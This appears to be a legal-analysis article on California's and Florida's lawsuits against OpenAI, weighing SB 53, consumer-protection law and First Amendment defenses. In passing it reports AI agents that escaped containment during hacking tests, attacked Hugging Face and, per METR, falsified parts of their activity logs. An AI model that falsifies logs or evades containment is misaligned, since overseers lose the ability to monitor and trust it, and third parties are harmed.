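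Experts also told Nolan that the models seemed to have reached "Critical", the framework's highest risk level, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development. Johnston conceded that the definition left room for dispute because it refers to flaws "of all severity levels". OpenAI did not say whether it considered the models Critical, and that silence would not violate the false-statement clause.

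### Why California did not rely on SB 53

The complaint's caption cites the Unfair Competition Law and a section of the Civil Code on public nuisances, but not SB 53. Headwaters Wire reports that California is asking for the Unfair Competition Law's penalty of up to $2,500 per violation, not SB 53's maximum of $1 million. California could still accuse OpenAI of breaking SB 53 without suing under that act directly, because the Unfair Competition Law prohibits "unlawful" business practices and lets the state sue under it for violations of other statutes.

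State officials had already decided that the attack did not trigger a different part of SB 53, which requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at that office, testified at a legislative hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. KQED explains that the act covers incidents that injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

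That explanation is probably too simple. The act's category for deceptive models requires no injury and excludes only tests designed to provoke deception. OpenAI was instead testing its models' hacking ability, and METR found that agents had falsified parts of their activity logs. Someone could reasonably argue that OpenAI should have reported the falsification, though the state would have to show that the deception materially increased catastrophic risk.

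The reporting threshold does not limit the false-statement clause, so a developer can violate the clause by lying about its safeguards even if nothing goes wrong. Bonta more likely chose the Unfair Competition Law for practical reasons. That law applies to statements OpenAI made before SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and it has no good-faith exemption. Under SB 53, California would also have to connect a claim about test environments to catastrophic risk, and OpenAI could argue that such claims concern ordinary computer security. The older law has survived decades of litigation, while a case under SB 53 would invite a challenge to the act itself.

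OpenAI seems to accept that SB 53 has gaps. In August it asked California to strengthen the act (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

### How general deception laws work

The Unfair Competition Law prohibits "fraudulent" business practices. To prove that a practice is fraudulent, the state has to show that it is likely to deceive. The state does not have to prove the elements of common-law fraud or find anyone who believed the claim or lost money.

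In *Lavie v. Procter & Gamble* (2003), a man suffered stomach bleeding after taking a painkiller that its maker had advertised as gentler on the stomach than aspirin. A California appeals court required a probability, rather than a mere possibility, that a significant share of the targeted consumers, acting reasonably, could be misled. To challenge OpenAI's assurances under this standard, California would have to identify the targeted consumers. A company that buys access to a model might take "constant oversight" to mean that someone would notice if the model attacked another company during a test. Many people who use ChatGPT for recipes have probably never read about OpenAI's test environments.

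Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act also does not require the state to prove an intent to deceive, but the state can collect penalties only for willful violations. These include cases where the company did not know its conduct was deceptive but should have known.

| | California's Unfair Competition Law | Florida's deceptive practices act | SB 53's false-statement clause |
|---|---|---|---|
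| Subject | Any | Any | Catastrophic risk, its management and framework compliance |
| Setting | Business practices | Trade or commerce | Any |
| What the state must show | The claim is likely to deceive a reasonable audience | The claim is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer | The claim is materially false or misleading |
| Fault needed for a penalty | None | Knew or should have known | None, but an honest and reasonable statement is exempt |
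| Maximum penalty per violation | $2,500 | $10,000 | $1 million |
| Who can sue | Attorney General, local prosecutors and people who lost money | State prosecutors and people who were harmed | Attorney General |

One maximum penalty under SB 53 equals 400 maximum penalties under the Unfair Competition Law, or 100 under Florida's law. A company with hundreds of millions of users could easily reach those numbers if a court counts each misleading communication as a violation. SB 53 is more useful against a false statement that the company makes once to a small audience, such as a single line in a system card.

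### Florida's suit and the attorneys general's letter

Florida's case is mainly about consumer advertising. Attorney General James Uthmeier sued five OpenAI entities and Altman personally on June 1, 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) accuses them of marketing ChatGPT as safe and reliable when they knew it was dangerous. Its examples include messages assuring parents that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers, advertisements showing it helping to run a farm, and Altman's description of one version as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". Florida says these advertisements did not disclose that ChatGPT can make mistakes, and contrasts them with a study in which AI chatbots, including ChatGPT, gave flawed answers to about 45% of questions about the news. The state also alleges that ChatGPT contributed to suicides and mass shootings.

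PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists ten counts in the suit, including negligence, public nuisance and fraudulent misrepresentation. The fraud claim requires more proof than the deceptive practices claim, but OpenAI would have no First Amendment defense if Florida proved fraud. Uthmeier has said that penalties could total billions of dollars, according to the University of Auckland's *Is OpenAI putting profit over public safety?* (2026). At $10,000 per violation, penalties of $1 billion would require 100,000 violations. Florida says ChatGPT has millions of users in the state.

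None of Florida's main examples concerns catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it, so the act would not have covered most of these advertisements even if OpenAI had published them only in California.

On August 3, 2026, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other state attorneys general, including those of Florida and Texas, sent Altman a letter, stopping short of a lawsuit. They told him that OpenAI "may have violated" consumer protection and data privacy laws by failing to contain its models. They asked the company to preserve records, including its public statements about the Hugging Face attack, and to stop running tests that prompt its models to carry out advanced hacking. They did not identify a false statement or explain who was deceived or how, so a consumer protection case based on the letter alone would have to treat careless testing as an unfair practice.

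### OpenAI's possible First Amendment defenses

OpenAI's constitutional defense is weakest for the advertisements Florida cites. They are commercial speech, which the First Amendment does not protect if it is misleading. The company could still argue that some of them were puffery, meaning boasts so vague or exaggerated that no reasonable buyer would take them as fact. For example, few people would take an offer of a team of experts literally when buying a chatbot subscription. Telling parents that a product is safe for teenagers is harder to defend as puffery, especially if the company's own research suggested otherwise.

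OpenAI could defend some of the assurances in California's complaint as opinions, since "appropriate safeguards" is close to one and "robust monitoring" is only slightly more definite. California's case would be stronger if it showed that these phrases implied specific facts, such as that someone was watching the tests at all hours. "Constant oversight" is nearly a direct claim that someone was.

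OpenAI could also argue that it wrote about its testing to inform a public debate, not to sell anything. *Kasky v. Nike* would help California answer this argument in state court, because OpenAI was describing its own operations and many of its readers were potential customers. If a court still treated some of the assurances as noncommercial speech, California would probably have to prove that OpenAI knew they were false or was reckless about whether they were true. The state's phrase "ignored or missed" would then matter, because the people responsible for the assurances may have been reckless if they knew of the warning signs and ignored them, but were careless at most if they missed them.

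To defend its statements about complying with the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI would rely on the framework's ambiguous wording. That defense is stronger for GPT-5.3-Codex than for the monitoring claim. Readers can disagree about when a safeguard applies, but if the framework called for continuous monitoring and nobody noticed escaped agents for weeks, OpenAI could claim compliance only by giving "continuous" a very unusual meaning.

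Executives' warnings and forecasts raise a different issue, because they can be used against a company even when they are true. California cites OpenAI's warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks, which the company gave for nearly a decade, to show that it understood the danger. The state does not accuse OpenAI of lying in those warnings. The First Amendment generally allows this use, since the Supreme Court held in *Wisconsin v. Mitchell* (1993) that a prosecutor may use a person's speech as evidence of motive or intent. But using warnings this way gives companies another reason to say less about risk.

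The nuisance claim mostly avoids the First Amendment because letting a model escape is not speech. OpenAI would have a stronger First Amendment defense if California based the claim on how the company promoted its products, but even then precedent favors the state. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court upheld nuisance liability for companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes. The court rejected their First Amendment defense because the promotions misleadingly implied that this use was safe.

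### Why OpenAI cannot use California's early-dismissal law

California has a law against SLAPPs, or strategic lawsuits against public participation, which people file to silence critics by driving up their legal costs. A defendant can ask the court to strike a claim that arises from speech on a public issue. The plaintiff must then show, early in the case, that it will probably win. The request normally pauses the exchange of evidence, and a defendant that succeeds can recover its legal fees.

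OpenAI would benefit greatly from such a pause, because California's case depends on internal records. But the law exempts enforcement actions that the Attorney General or a local prosecutor brings in the name of the people of California, and Bonta sued in their name. In *People v. Health Laboratories of North America* (2001), a state appeals court upheld the exemption in a case about the advertising of a diet product. The court found it reasonable for the legislature to spare public prosecutors this extra hurdle in consumer protection cases. The exemption would also apply to a suit under SB 53, which only the Attorney General can bring.

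OpenAI can still raise the First Amendment in an ordinary motion to dismiss, as the timber company did successfully in *Pacific Lumber*. The court would have to assume that the facts alleged in California's complaint are true, so the motion would work best against claims that fail even if those facts are true, such as a claim that challenges an obvious statement of opinion.

California's early-dismissal law exempts suits by public prosecutors, but not suits by private plaintiffs. A nonprofit has also sued OpenAI in California over the Hugging Face attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. OpenAI could try to use the law against that suit, but the nonprofit's main complaint is that the company failed to control its agents, which a court is unlikely to regard as speech.

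Florida's version of the law does apply to suits by government bodies. It would help OpenAI only if Uthmeier's case lacked merit and he had filed it primarily because of speech that the law protects, such as statements to officials or in news reports and similar works. Advertisements for ChatGPT probably do not qualify.
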